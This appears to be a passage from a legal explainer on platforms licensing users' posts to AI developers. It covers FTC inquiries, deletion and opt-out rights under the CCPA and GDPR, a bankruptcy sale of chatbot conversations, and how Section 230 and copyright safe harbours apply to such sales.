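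On 14 March 2024, a month after the warning, the FTC notified Reddit of a non-public inquiry into how the company supplied its users' posts to AI developers (Axios, *FTC launches inquiry into Reddit's AI deals, ahead of IPO*, 2024). Reddit disclosed the letter the next day, less than a week before its shares began trading. The company said that the FTC's interest did not surprise it, given how new these deals were, and that it did not believe it had engaged in any unfair or deceptive practice (Reuters, *Reddit receives FTC inquiry on AI-related deals ahead of IPO*, 2024).

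The FTC has announced no case or settlement from the inquiry. Its September 2024 staff report on nine social media and video companies, including Reddit, found that people had little or no say over how automated systems used their data. But the report drew on answers to orders the FTC issued in 2020, before the licensing deals.

Reddit would have had a fair defence against an FTC claim. The FTC's warning is about companies that go back on privacy commitments, and Gateway had promised not to share the data. Reddit, by contrast, had told users since at least the early 2010s that their posts were public and that it could license them to others. The FTC would have needed to show that selling the archive for training broke some promise, or that it injured users in a way they could not reasonably avoid. A platform that had promised to keep content private would be much more vulnerable to such a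 claim.

### Opting out and deleting

Ana can still try to stop further use of her guide, but how easily she can do so depends mostly on the platform's default setting. LinkedIn and X include users in AI training by default, while YouTube excludes them from training by outside companies. Most people keep the default because they rarely change settings, and someone who left years ago will never see the setting. Opting out also affects only future training, and LinkedIn tells members that it does not undo training that has already happened.

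Reddit's agreement has no opt-out, so users can withdraw a post only by deleting it. Deleting an account removes the username but leaves the text in place, so Ana has to delete the guide itself, preferably before she closes the account. Under Reddit's Public Content Policy, its licensees must then respect the deletion, but scrapers have not promised to do so. Users have no practical way to check that licensees comply.

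Some platforms resist deletion. When Stack Overflow signed its deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some contributors tried to delete or deface their best answers in protest. Moderators restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. The site's rules treat answers that others rely on as part of the public collection, and contributors can't revoke the Creative Commons licence they posted under.

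Removing the guide from a model that has already trained on it is harder than deleting it from a database. Training makes small adjustments to billions of numbers over a huge quantity of text, and leaves no separate record of one post that an engineer could erase. The reliable remedy is to train the model again without the guide, which no developer will do for one user. Researchers have developed less computationally intensive ways to make a model "unlearn" particular text, but it is difficult to confirm that the text is gone.

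Regulators can order more than a user can request. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the pictures and the models and algorithms it had built with them. Loeb & Loeb was thinking of this kind of remedy when it advised clients to take the 2024 warning seriously. But Everalbum was a small company, and the FTC has never made a developer destroy a leading language model.

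### California privacy rights

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to have a business delete personal information it collected from them, and to opt out of its sale. A business that receives a deletion request must generally pass it on to the companies it sold the information to. "Sale" includes any exchange for something of value, so a data licensing deal could qualify.

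But the Act does not count "publicly available" information as personal information, and that category includes what a person has made available to the general public. A post on an open Reddit forum therefore very likely falls outside the Act. The rights are more useful for direct messages, account details and posts that the author restricted to a particular audience. A 2024 amendment made clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, so Californians have an argument, at least on paper, for having these kinds of data deleted from a model. However, platforms were least likely to have sold such data.

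### The European right to object

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a post that identifies its author is personal data even if it is public, and a company needs a legal basis for using it. Platforms that train on posts have mostly relied on "legitimate interests", a basis that does not require consent but gives people a right to object under Article 21. If someone objects, the company must stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A copyright licence in the terms of service, however broad, does not remove this right.

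The main test was Meta's plan to train AI on European users' posts, which it paused in June 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with public posts by adults, and offered a form for objecting. A German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order to stop it. On 23 May 2025 the court refused, finding that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, partly because users could avoid the training by objecting or by making their posts private. Meta started training four days later. It accepted objections without asking for reasons, which is more generous than Article 21 requires, but an objection made after training began could not remove a post from a model already trained on it.

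LinkedIn followed in November 2025. The Dutch data protection authority had urged members to switch off the training setting beforehand, warning that LinkedIn intended to use data going back to 2003 and that people lose control of their data once it is in a model. The dispute over Ana's guide would therefore be resolved differently in Europe. A member's old posts are available for training unless she opts out, whatever she understood in 2003, but she can opt out without proving anything about her original licence.

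X began training Grok on European posts in 2024, before most users knew of the setting, and the Irish regulator took it to the High Court in Dublin that August. X permanently agreed not to use posts it had processed for training between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The regulator opened a wider inquiry into Grok in April 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that AI development can rely on legitimate interests, and to give people an unconditional right to object.

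### When the company that holds the data is sold

Users may also find that the company they dealt with no longer has their data. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. Its most distinctive asset was its users' conversations, many of them intimate. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of these chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. When it announced the result, the company said user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

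US bankruptcy law offers some protection when a bankrupt company sells users' personal information. If the company's privacy policy prohibited such transfers when it filed for bankruptcy, the sale must either be consistent with the policy or be approved by a judge after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed. Many companies avoid this restriction by reserving the right in their policies to transfer data in a merger or bankruptcy. The genetic testing company 23andMe had such a clause when it went through bankruptcy in 2025. The court appointed an ombudsman anyway, and several states sued to block the sale, but the judge approved it.

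Unlike Reddit posts, Character.AI chats were private, so California's exclusion for public information does not apply, and a quiet change of use would come much closer to what the FTC warned against. California does not treat a transfer of data in a bankruptcy as a "sale", so users cannot stop it by opting out of sales. But a buyer that wants to use the data in a way materially inconsistent with what the original company promised must first give users prominent notice of the new practice. An adult who does not want a new owner to have the chats can ask Character.AI to delete them before the deal closes.

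## Does holding rights in a post make the platform liable for what it says?

The builder whom Ana falsely accused can sue her, but Section 230 will almost certainly defeat a defamation claim against the platform. Suppose he then learns that the platform has licensed her post to an AI developer for money. He might argue as follows:

1. Section 230 protects platforms because posts are someone else's.
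2. A platform that licenses posts for money treats them as its own.
3. It can't do both, so it must give up either the shield or the money.

A federal judge has come close to writing that holding rights in a post makes a platform liable for what it says. This argument fails as a reading of the statute, mainly because a post can be "someone else's" in two ways. Ana's post is someone else's under Section 230 because she wrote it, and under copyright because she owns it. The argument is much stronger as a complaint about fairness.

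### Judge Alsup's remark

The best-known version comes from Judge William Alsup in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided on 9 May 2024. X had sued Bright Data, a company that scrapes public web pages and sells the results. As a non-exclusive licensee, X could not sue for copyright infringement, so it relied on contract and other state-law claims.

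Alsup reasoned that X did not take ownership of its users' posts, or an exclusive licence to them, because doing so "would jeopardize X Corp.'s safe harbors", meaning Section 230 and the DMCA safe harbour for copyright infringement by users. He wrote that X "wants it both ways", keeping these protections while also excluding others as a copyright owner could.

Alsup's comment was an aside. Nobody had sued X over the content of a post, and X had not taken ownership of any, so he didn't need to decide whether a platform loses Section 230 protection for posts it owns. He dismissed the claims about scraping and selling data because copyright law displaced them, and his reasoning didn't depend on Section 230. He cited no case in which a platform had lost that protection by acquiring a copyright. Even if he had ruled on the point, other judges could disagree, because a trial court's decisions don't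 bind other courts.

Alsup's complaint was also narrower than the builder's. He objected to X stopping other companies from copying posts that X did not own while charging for access to them. His remark doesn't fit a platform that licenses its archive and leaves scrapers alone. It fits Reddit better, since Reddit sues scrapers.

### Writing a post and owning it

*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* defines an information content provider by the "creation or development" of information. Neither that definition nor the liability shield mentions ownership, copyright or payment. If Ana sold her copyright, she would still be the person who wrote the false sentence.

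Copyright ownership doesn't determine liability in print either. A newspaper is liable for printing a reader's defamatory letter, even though the reader normally keeps the copyright. Copyright was never the reason for the liability that Section 230 removes, so acquiring a copyright probably shouldn't restore it.

Plaintiffs have argued in court, without success, that a platform loses its immunity if it owns users' posts. In *Finkel v. Facebook* (2009), a young woman sued Facebook over a group in which four former classmates had posted statements about her sex life and health. She argued that Facebook's terms gave it an ownership interest in the posts. Justice Debra James of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, dismissed the claim because ownership "plays no role in the Act's statutory scheme". She refused to penalise the plaintiff for raising the argument, since no earlier case had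 rejected it. The Digital Media Law Project's *Finkel v. Facebook* also describes copyright ownership as seemingly irrelevant, and notes that the plaintiff misread the terms. They included a licence from users, which Facebook would not have needed if it owned their posts.

The fullest appellate discussion of this question is Judge David Barron's opinion for the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, in *Small Justice LLC v. Xcentric Ventures LLC* (2017). Christian DuPont had posted two attacks on a lawyer, Richard Goren, on Ripoff Report, a complaints site that Xcentric ran. Goren sued DuPont, who did not defend the case, and the state court transferred the copyright in both posts to Goren. Goren then sued Xcentric for libel and copyright infringement.

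Goren argued that Xcentric had become the posts' provider because its terms claimed an exclusive licence to every post and it held itself out as the copyright owner. The First Circuit disagreed, because Xcentric had not changed what DuPont wrote and claiming the copyright did not encourage him to write it. The court also held that directing search engines to copy the posts did not make Xcentric their provider.

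Goldman (2017), in *First Circuit Rejects Copyright Workaround to Section 230*, called Goren's arguments tired and hoped the case was over. The trial judge had found that DuPont never signed a valid transfer, so Xcentric held only a non-exclusive licence. The First Circuit therefore decided only that *claiming* ownership doesn't forfeit Section 230 protection. The trial judge had gone further and said that acquiring the copyright wouldn't forfeit it either, which seems right, though the appeal did not squarely test that point.

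### Paying for posts, choosing them and editing them

Even if ownership doesn't affect a platform's liability, involvement might, because a platform that pays for, selects or edits content looks more like a newspaper than a noticeboard. Courts have nonetheless given platforms wide latitude to do these things without losing Section 230 protection.

*Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerned a gossip column that the internet service AOL licensed from Matt Drudge for $3,000 a month, his only regular income. AOL could remove items from the column and require reasonable changes. It sought subscribers with a press release announcing that it had hired Drudge. In August 1997 the column reported that Sidney Blumenthal, who was about to start work at the White House, had a hidden history of beating his wife. Drudge retracted the story the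 next day and later apologised, and the Blumenthals sued both him and AOL.

The Blumenthals argued that a newspaper that printed the same column without reading it would be liable. Judge Paul Friedman agreed, but held that Congress had chosen a different rule for online services. AOL was immune because nobody there had written or edited the story and the Blumenthals had no evidence that Drudge was AOL's employee or agent. Goldman treats *Drudge* as the first defeat for the copyright argument. That slightly overstates the role of copyright, because the Blumenthals relied more on the payments, the promotion and the editorial rights. But AOL was far more involved in Drudge's column than Reddit is in Ana's post, since it had sought him out, paid him and promoted him by name.

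In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a handyman, Robert Smith, emailed Ton Cremers an accusation that Ellen Batzel, a lawyer, owned paintings looted by the Nazis. Cremers made small changes and sent the message to subscribers of his email newsletter about museum security and stolen art. The Ninth Circuit held that "development" requires something more substantial than selecting material and editing it while keeping "its basic form and message", so Cremers was not the message's content provider.

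The case limits Section 230's protection in a way that matters to platforms selling private messages. Smith said he never meant his email to be published. The court held that Section 230 protects a publisher only if a reasonable person in its position would have concluded that the author supplied the material for publication online, and it sent the case back to decide that point. Ana's post easily qualifies because she put it on a public page, but a message she sent to a friend through the same platform would not.

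Judge Ronald Gould dissented. He argued that choosing an item for publication changes it by adding the chooser's "imprimatur" to it.

Judge Gould would have limited Section 230's protection to defendants who took no active part in selecting the material. Other Ninth Circuit judges, dissenting when the court refused to rehear the case, argued that selecting and editing before publication is development. The majority replied that choosing what to publish and choosing what to leave out are the same activity, and that Congress passed Section 230 to protect services that screen content. Even Gould's test would do little to help the builder, because a platform that licenses its whole archive has not selected Ana's post.

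*Roommates.com*, the flat-sharing case that established the material contribution test, explained the test with an example about editing. If an editor deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork, the edit makes an innocent message libellous, and Section 230 doesn't protect the editor. Correcting the spelling of a message that was already libellous doesn't remove the protection.

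The Sixth Circuit adopted the same test in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014). The gossip site TheDirty.com invited anonymous submissions, and its operator, Nik Richie, chose which to publish and added his own comments. Several posts made sexual allegations about Sarah Jones, a schoolteacher and cheerleader. A jury awarded her $38,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, according to Justia's *Jones v. Dirty World Entm't* (2014).

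The trial judge in that case came closer to the builder's argument than any other court has. He held that Richie's conduct amounted to an "adoption and ratification" of the posts (Raysman 2014).

On that view, a site that treats someone's words as its own becomes responsible for them. The Sixth Circuit reversed. Richie had selected and edited the posts and added what Proskauer's *Sixth Circuit Reinforces CDA Immunity, Reverses Lower Court* (2014) calls sophomoric comments, but his comments were not defamatory and he had not contributed to what made the posts defamatory. A licence that a platform sells a year after Ana wrote her post does not contribute to making her sentence false.

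### Does a licensing platform treat posts as its own?

The builder's argument also depends on the often false assumption that people sell only what they own. A tenant whose lease allows subletting can rent out a room and keep the rent without owning the house. A platform with a sublicensable licence is in a similar position.

Alsup himself relied on the limits of a non-exclusive licence. X went beyond its licence when it tried to keep Bright Data away from posts that belonged to users and called them "its data". A platform that talks like this does treat posts as its own, but that contradicts its own terms of service and copyright law, and the remedy is to reject its claim against the scraper, as Alsup did. The builder gains nothing from the contradiction, because X's description of the data doesn't change who wrote the posts.

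Lawyers and journalists who criticised Alsup's remark made a similar point about exclusive rights. *Copyright and the Right to Scrape Data*, a post on Property, intangible, a blog about intellectual property ownership, called the remark a "false equivalency" because it equates the holder of an exclusive right with the speaker. It added that the Copyright Act does not prevent an exclusive licensee that did not create the content from also being a service provider under the DMCA. Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* welcomed the decision but doubted that assigning copyright to X would change the Section 230 analysis, and called the hypothetical weird.

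Some of Techdirt's readers defended Alsup in the comments. One argued that a platform that demanded the copyright in every post would in effect be hosting only its own content. Another asked whether any other rights holder could escape liability by pointing out that it had only bought the work. A book publisher could not, but it is liable because it publishes the book, and it would be just as liable if the author had kept the copyright. A third reader put the issue well by asking whether holding the rights is the same as authorship, since Section 230 is about authorship.

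Alsup was cautious in writing "jeopardize," which implies only a risk of losing the protection. Courts have tested the point so little that a platform's lawyers might sensibly advise against taking ownership. Neither Alsup nor his critics named a platform that had lost Section 230 protection by owning its users' posts.

### The argument from fairness

The charge is more persuasive as a claim about what platforms deserve. In *Drudge*, Friedman described Section 230 as a tacit bargain that gave services immunity as an incentive to police themselves. He thought AOL had taken all the benefits and accepted none of the burdens. If he had been writing "on a clean slate", he would have sided with the Blumenthals, because he thought a company with editorial control over a writer whose work it promotes should be at least as liable for that work as a bookshop would be.

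Data licensing strengthens the complaint because a platform that sells its archive is paid for what the posts contain. If the author of a defamatory post is anonymous or has no money, the victim goes uncompensated while the platform keeps the fee. The Ninth Circuit majority in *Batzel* admitted that Section 230 can produce troubling results, since a service that can't be liable has little reason to remove a post even after learning it is false. It suggested that Congress might copy the DMCA's notice-and-takedown procedure.

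Still, it is hard to explain why a platform should lose the shield for licensing posts when it doesn't lose it for selling advertising. Reddit makes about 95% of its money from advertising, which it can sell only because people come to read the posts. AOL used Drudge's gossip to attract subscribers. Congress knew that online services were businesses, and one of the statute's stated policies is to preserve a "vibrant and competitive free market" for them. The shield exists because nobody can vet so much speech in advance, and licensing doesn't make it any easier to check 26 billion items for defamation.

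Fairness is therefore a reasonably good argument for amending Section 230, but not a reason for a court to read an ownership exception into the statute. Friedman reached the same conclusion about AOL, dismissing the claim even though he thought the result unfair.

### Justice Thomas, *Moody* and *Anderson*

Justice Clarence Thomas has made a similar accusation about free speech. In *Doe v. Snap*, a teenager whose science teacher had groomed him through Snapchat sued the company that runs it, and the lower courts dismissed the case under Section 230. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 July 2024, and Thomas dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. He wrote that platforms call users' content their own speech when they want First Amendment protection, then deny that they are the speakers when someone sues them over it. He thought the Court should consider whether Section 230 requires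 this. His dissent has no legal force, but it showed that two justices were interested in the question.

He was responding to *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Court had decided the day before. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms could moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis, but Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed using its own standards for what to include. She left aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour.

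The two positions are easier to reconcile than Thomas suggests. The editor of a poetry anthology expresses something by choosing and ordering the poems, but did not write them. In the same way, a feed can be the platform's expression while each post in it remains the user's. Copyright law can likewise give an editor a thin copyright in the selection and none in the poems. The positions are harder to reconcile when the selection itself causes the harm.

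Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after trying a "blackout challenge" she had seen on TikTok's For You page, a feed of videos the app chooses for each user. In August 2024, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, revived her mother's lawsuit. It reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression under *Moody v. NetChoice*, then TikTok's recommendation of the video was TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. The court indicated that it might have ruled differently if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

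Other appeals courts have mostly reached the opposite conclusion. The Second Circuit in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) and the Ninth Circuit in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) had already held that recommending a user's content doesn't make a platform its provider. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claims because arranging content is part of what publishers do, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

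New York judges have ruled both ways. In June 2025 a trial judge refused to dismiss a case against TikTok and Meta over the death of Zackery Nazario, a fifteen-year-old who had been "subway surfing" (riding on the outside of a train). Pospis Law's *Section 230 Did Not Bar Claims Against TikTok & Meta* (2025) reports that the judge distinguished the case from those about neutral algorithms because the complaint alleged that the platforms had flooded Zackery with dangerous challenges he had not searched for.

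A month later, a New York appeals court dismissed claims against platforms over the racist murders at a Buffalo grocery store in May 2022. Justice Stephen Lindley's opinion in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025) drew on both *Force* and *Moody*, according to Midpage's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Lindley declined to follow *Anderson*. He reasoned that Section 230 protected the platforms if their recommendations were not their own speech, and that the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations were. Two of the five judges dissented.

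Lindley's reasoning is less secure for other kinds of claim. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, concluded that First Amendment protection is probably narrower than the statutory shield. Defamation is the clearest example. The First Amendment allows a private person such as the builder to win a defamation suit if he proves the defendant was at least negligent about the truth. Section 230 would defeat the same suit even if the platform had known the post was false.

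*Anderson* wouldn't help the builder much, however. If the platform's algorithm showed Ana's post to everyone in his town, the decision to show it might be the platform's speech under *Anderson*, but the false statement that injured him would still be Ana's. The ruling also doesn't fit data licensing well, because a platform that hands over its whole archive expresses very little by doing so. It would be more relevant if the platform selected and sold, for example, the most alarming posts about builders.

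### Ana's post under four arrangements

Ana posts under the usual terms, and the platform sublicenses her post to an AI developer. The builder's claim against the platform over the copy on its site still fails after the sale, because Ana is the only person who created or developed the post. Whether Section 230 also covers supplying the post to the developer depends on whether selling it counts as publishing.

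Copying posts in bulk doesn't normally make someone their "information content provider" under Section 230. In *Monsarrat v. Newman* (2022), the First Circuit held that the law protected a man who had copied an online community's posts, some of them allegedly defamatory, from one site to another.

If the platform's terms transfer the copyright itself, and a court accepts Ana's click as a signature, the platform could sue a magazine that copied her post. The builder could cite Alsup's remark, and the platform could cite the statute, *Finkel* and most of the reasoning in *Small Justice*. The platform should win, though this is less certain than for an ordinary licence, only because the company in the First Circuit case claimed ownership it did not have.

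The platform offers Ana $200 to write about her experience with local builders. If she works as an independent contractor and decides what to write, Section 230 protects the platform under *Drudge*. If she is an employee writing as part of her job, the post is the platform's own speech rather than another provider's, so Section 230 does not protect the platform.

The platform's instructions matter too. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a website paid researchers to obtain people's confidential telephone records and sold the records to customers. The Tenth Circuit held that the site had helped develop the unlawful content because it had sought out and paid for what made the content unlawful. A platform that asked Ana for an honest review would be in AOL's position, but one that offered her a bonus for accusing the builder of a crime, whether or not the accusation was true, would be much closer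 to Accusearch's.

The platform uses its own language model to summarise posts about local builders, much as Reddit Answers, which Reddit launched in December 2024, composes replies from Reddit posts. This is the arrangement most likely to make the platform lose its Section 230 protection, and the risk doesn't depend on whether the platform holds a licence to the posts or owns them.

Suppose the summary reads "The builder has a conviction for fraud," which Ana never wrote. The platform's software introduced the false statement, like the editor who deletes the word "not", so the builder can argue that the platform created what makes the summary defamatory. He would still have to prove the rest of his case, including fault.

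A faithful summary is a harder case. Suppose it reads, "One customer reports that he took another family's deposit and disappeared." The platform has put Ana's accusation into its own words. It would rely on *Batzel*, because the summary keeps her basic message, and on the material contribution test, because it added nothing defamatory. It could also cite subsection (f)(4), which lists software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" among the tools that a protected service may provide.

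New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, also sided with the platform in *Shiamili v. Real Estate Group of New York* (2011). The operators of a property blog had moved a user's comment attacking a rival into its own post and added embellishments. The court held them immune, but by four votes to three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Court of Appeals Adopts Broad View of Section 230 Immunity* (2011) described the result as an expansive view of the statute.

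The builder has good replies. Subsection (f)(4) describes who can claim the shield, but a company on that list still loses it for information it creates itself. The material contribution test interprets "development", whereas a platform that generates new sentences arguably engages in "creation", the other word in the definition. In *Batzel* and *Shiamili*, readers still saw the user's own words. Justice Gorsuch suggested at oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations, that AI-generated text goes beyond digesting content and falls outside the shield, but the Court decided the case without settling the point.

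A court could reasonably rule either way on the faithful summary. The platform's position would be strongest if it quoted Ana's words, marked them as hers and linked to her post, since the builder would then again be suing over something she wrote.

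## Does Section 230 cover the sale itself?

Suppose the platform has sold its archive, including Ana's post, to an AI developer. The builder might sue the platform over the copy it supplied, or over something the developer's chatbot later tells a customer about him. Ana might sue over the sale. Section 230 should defeat the builder's claim over the copy but probably gives the platform little protection against Ana's claim. Whether it defeats the chatbot claim is harder to predict, though that claim also has problems unrelated to the statute.

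No court appears to have applied Section 230 to an AI data licensing deal. The closest cases involve companies that sold phone records, background checks, yearbook photographs and holiday bookings. Judges have disagreed about when selling other people's information counts as publishing it.

### The copy supplied to the AI developer

The sale doesn't change the fact that Ana wrote the false sentence, so the platform can still show that the information came from someone else. The platform also runs an interactive computer service. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), which involved a website that sold confidential phone records, the FTC argued that a site isn't such a service if its customers can't interact with one another. The Tenth Circuit doubted this because the statutory definition covers anything that gives multiple users access to a server. A feed that several AI developers query would qualify.

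The dispute is therefore about whether the builder's claim treats the platform as a publisher. A company that sends files to one customer under a private contract isn't publishing them in the everyday sense, but in defamation law, telling a statement to one person other than the victim is enough to count as publishing it.

The Fourth Circuit relied on this older meaning in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022). Public Data collected criminal, voting and driving records, put them into its own format and allegedly sold 50 million searches and reports a year. The plaintiffs accused it of breaking the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that sell reports on consumers. Judge Julius Richardson held that a claim treats a defendant as a publisher only if it bases liability on passing information to third parties and on something improper in the content. Section 230 therefore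 didn't protect Public Data from the claim that it refused to give people their own files, because a person isn't a third party to a file about herself. It also didn't protect the company from the claim that it failed to obtain certifications from employers, because that claim didn't depend on improper content.

Goldman (2022), in *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230*, called the opinion terrible and thought it did extensive damage to the statute. Yet even the opinion's narrow reading of the statute protects the platform from the builder's claim. The builder complains that the platform passed Ana's post to a third party and that the post is false, which meets both of Richardson's conditions. Neither condition depends on whether the recipient paid.

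The builder would defeat his own defamation claim over the delivery if he argued that it wasn't publication because only software at the AI developer handled the post. Defamation requires that somebody other than the victim receive the statement and understand it.

*Accusearch* also gives the platform some support. The company claimed immunity as a publisher of records that others had supplied. Judge Timothy Tymkovich, concurring, thought the FTC was attacking the company's conduct, not the content of the records. The majority was inclined to disagree, since Accusearch would not have broken the law without publishing the records on its website, but it left the point open. Accusearch lost because it had sought out the confidential records, and had to give up nearly $200,000 in profits.

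The court contrasted this with *Ben Ezra v. America Online* (2000), in which AOL had bought stock prices from a vendor and some were wrong. AOL was immune because it had not asked for the errors. A platform that licenses Ana's post is in a similar position, because it wants the post but gains nothing from the false sentence in it.

Still, *Accusearch* is troubling for platforms because the majority defined "development" to include making information usable or available, which describes quite well what a platform does when it turns old threads into labelled records. Goldman, in *Roommates.com Infects the Tenth Circuit*, worried that online retailers might lose the shield when the goods they sell on their own account include republished third-party content. The majority narrowed its rule by holding that a company is responsible only if it specifically encourages what is offensive about the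 content. Ana's post was public before the sale, so selling it does not encourage anything offensive about it. Selling private messages would be different, because the disclosure itself would cause the harm, as it did with the phone records.

Whether Section 230 protects the platform also depends on what it adds before delivery. Public Data had allegedly replaced the details of criminal charges with its own summaries, and the Fourth Circuit held that this could make it a provider of the information. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California reached a similar conclusion in July 2025 about LiveRamp, which the plaintiffs accused of compiling and selling detailed profiles of people. A platform that compiled customers' posts into a file on each builder and sold it would run the same risk.

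A label that a platform attaches to content can count as the platform's own contribution. A tree branch injured a woman on a tour she had booked through Viator, which had given the tour a "Badge of Excellence". In September 2025, the judge treated the badge as Viator's own contribution at that stage of the case and distinguished it from Yelp's star ratings, which only combine customers' scores. Reddit's vote totals resemble the stars. If a platform marked Ana's post as reliable to get a better price for it, the label would be much more like the badge.

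### The yearbook cases

The yearbook lawsuits are the closest cases to a bulk sale of old material that people produced for another purpose. Ancestry, a genealogy company, built a database of about 730 million records from more than 450,000 school yearbooks and sold access by subscription. Meredith Callahan and Lawrence Abraham, two Californians who had never subscribed, sued the company over its use of their names and photographs.

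In *Callahan v. Ancestry.com* (2021), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury and, alternatively, because Section 230 protected Ancestry. The plaintiffs argued that Ancestry had received the yearbooks from donors, not from the people who made them. Beeler found no case that required a platform to get material from its original author. Ancestry had also extracted names and photographs, estimated people's ages and added buttons inviting visitors to upgrade, but Beeler thought these changes only added functions. The plaintiffs amended their complaint and lost again that June, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reported in *California District Court Holds Section 230 Immunity Bars Claims Against Ancestry.com* (2021).

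Callahan did better against PeopleConnect, whose site Classmates.com offered reprinted yearbooks for $99.95. In November 2021 another judge in the same court refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He applied the *Batzel* rule, under which the material must have been supplied for publication online. Yearbook publishers had printed the books for classmates, so a jury might decide that they never intended them to go online. In *Yearbook Defendants Lose Two More Section 230 Rulings*, Goldman (2021) objected that on this reasoning a platform would lose Section 230 protection whenever a user pasted in a newspaper article.

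Other judges refused protection for different reasons. In *Sessa v. Ancestry*, the judge held that Ancestry alone had put the yearbooks online. In *Yearbook Database Cases Are Vexing the Courts*, Goldman called this clearly wrong because Google's search engine does the same thing and keeps its protection. In *Bonilla v. Ancestry*, an Illinois judge held that a company that curated records for commercial gain was not a "passive conduit". That reasoning is weak, because the statute doesn't require passivity and most protected websites curate content for gain. *Knapke v. Classmates*, which Goldman covered in *Section 230 Doesn't Protect Yearbook Website's Ads*, is more convincing. The judge treated the site's advertisements as its own content even though they contained yearbook photographs.

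An appeal might have settled the disagreement, but in August 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that it lacked jurisdiction to review a denial of Section 230 immunity in another PeopleConnect case (Cullen and Dykman, *Ninth Circuit Determines It Lacks Jurisdiction To Review § 230 Immunity Issue*, 2023).

None of this helps the builder much. Even the judges who ruled against PeopleConnect and Ancestry would probably accept that Ana meant her post for the internet. The builder might say that she never meant it for an AI developer. But the *Batzel* rule, as a later order in *Callahan v. PeopleConnect* (2022) restates it, covers material supplied for publication on the internet "or other 'interactive computer service'", regardless of who eventually reads it. His argument is stronger for the pasted articles and scanned letters in a platform's archive, because the users who posted them plainly didn't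 write them.

### What the AI model says

Suppose a homeowner asks the developer's chatbot about the builder, and it answers that he took a family's deposit and disappeared. If the builder sues, the most obvious defendant is the developer, which Section 230 will protect only if the answer counts as information from someone else.

Courts have said little about whether Section 230 covers the sale itself. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the law firm Crowell's advice to clients, describes the treatment of AI tools that evaluate or summarise content as a question of first impression. The rulings it collects mostly concern platforms that apply AI to users' content. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal judge in California held that X kept its Section 230 immunity when it used AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), judges in the same court held that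 it was a question of fact whether Meta's tools for enhancing advertisements contributed enough to the ads for Meta to lose immunity.

In two prominent chatbot cases, the courts ruled on defences other than Section 230. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host who ChatGPT had falsely said was accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and Walters could not prove fault or damage. That same month a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death to go ahead. The company had relied mainly on the First Amendment. The choice of defences suggests that the companies' lawyers had little confidence in Section 230.

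Many scholars, including the law professor Eugene Volokh, share that doubt. The statute's co-authors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said they don't think it covers generative AI. Others argue that the answer should depend on how closely the output follows its sources, as it might for the platform's own summaries of Ana's post.

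## Do copyright and European hosting protections cover posts that a platform sells?

Section 230 doesn't stop Ana's neighbour from suing the platform over the roof photograph, either for showing it on the site or for copying it into the archive that the platform sold. Ana's licence doesn't cover the picture, so apart from fair use, the platform's main defence is the safe harbour in § 512, which the DMCA added to the Copyright Act in 1998.

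The copyright safe harbour almost certainly covers displaying posts on the site. It probably doesn't cover the copy sold to an AI developer, though no court appears to have ruled on such a sale. European law gives hosts a similar exemption, and the EU's highest court has counted one platform's broad terms against that platform.

### What § 512(c) requires of a host

Section 512 has separate safe harbours for four activities. Section 512(a) covers conduits, such as a broadband company carrying an email, which transmit material without modifying it between points that a user specifies. Conduits have no duty to take anything down. Alsup cited § 512(a) in his remark about X, but that provision doesn't fit a platform that stores posts for years. It fits a data licensing deal even less, because the platform, not Ana, decides to send her post to an AI developer.

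Hosts rely on § 512(c), which covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user" and protects a qualifying host from damages and most court orders. The host must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, accommodate the standard technical measures that copyright owners use to identify their works, and name an agent to receive complaints. It must also meet four conditions for the infringement in question:

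1. It stored the material at a user's direction.
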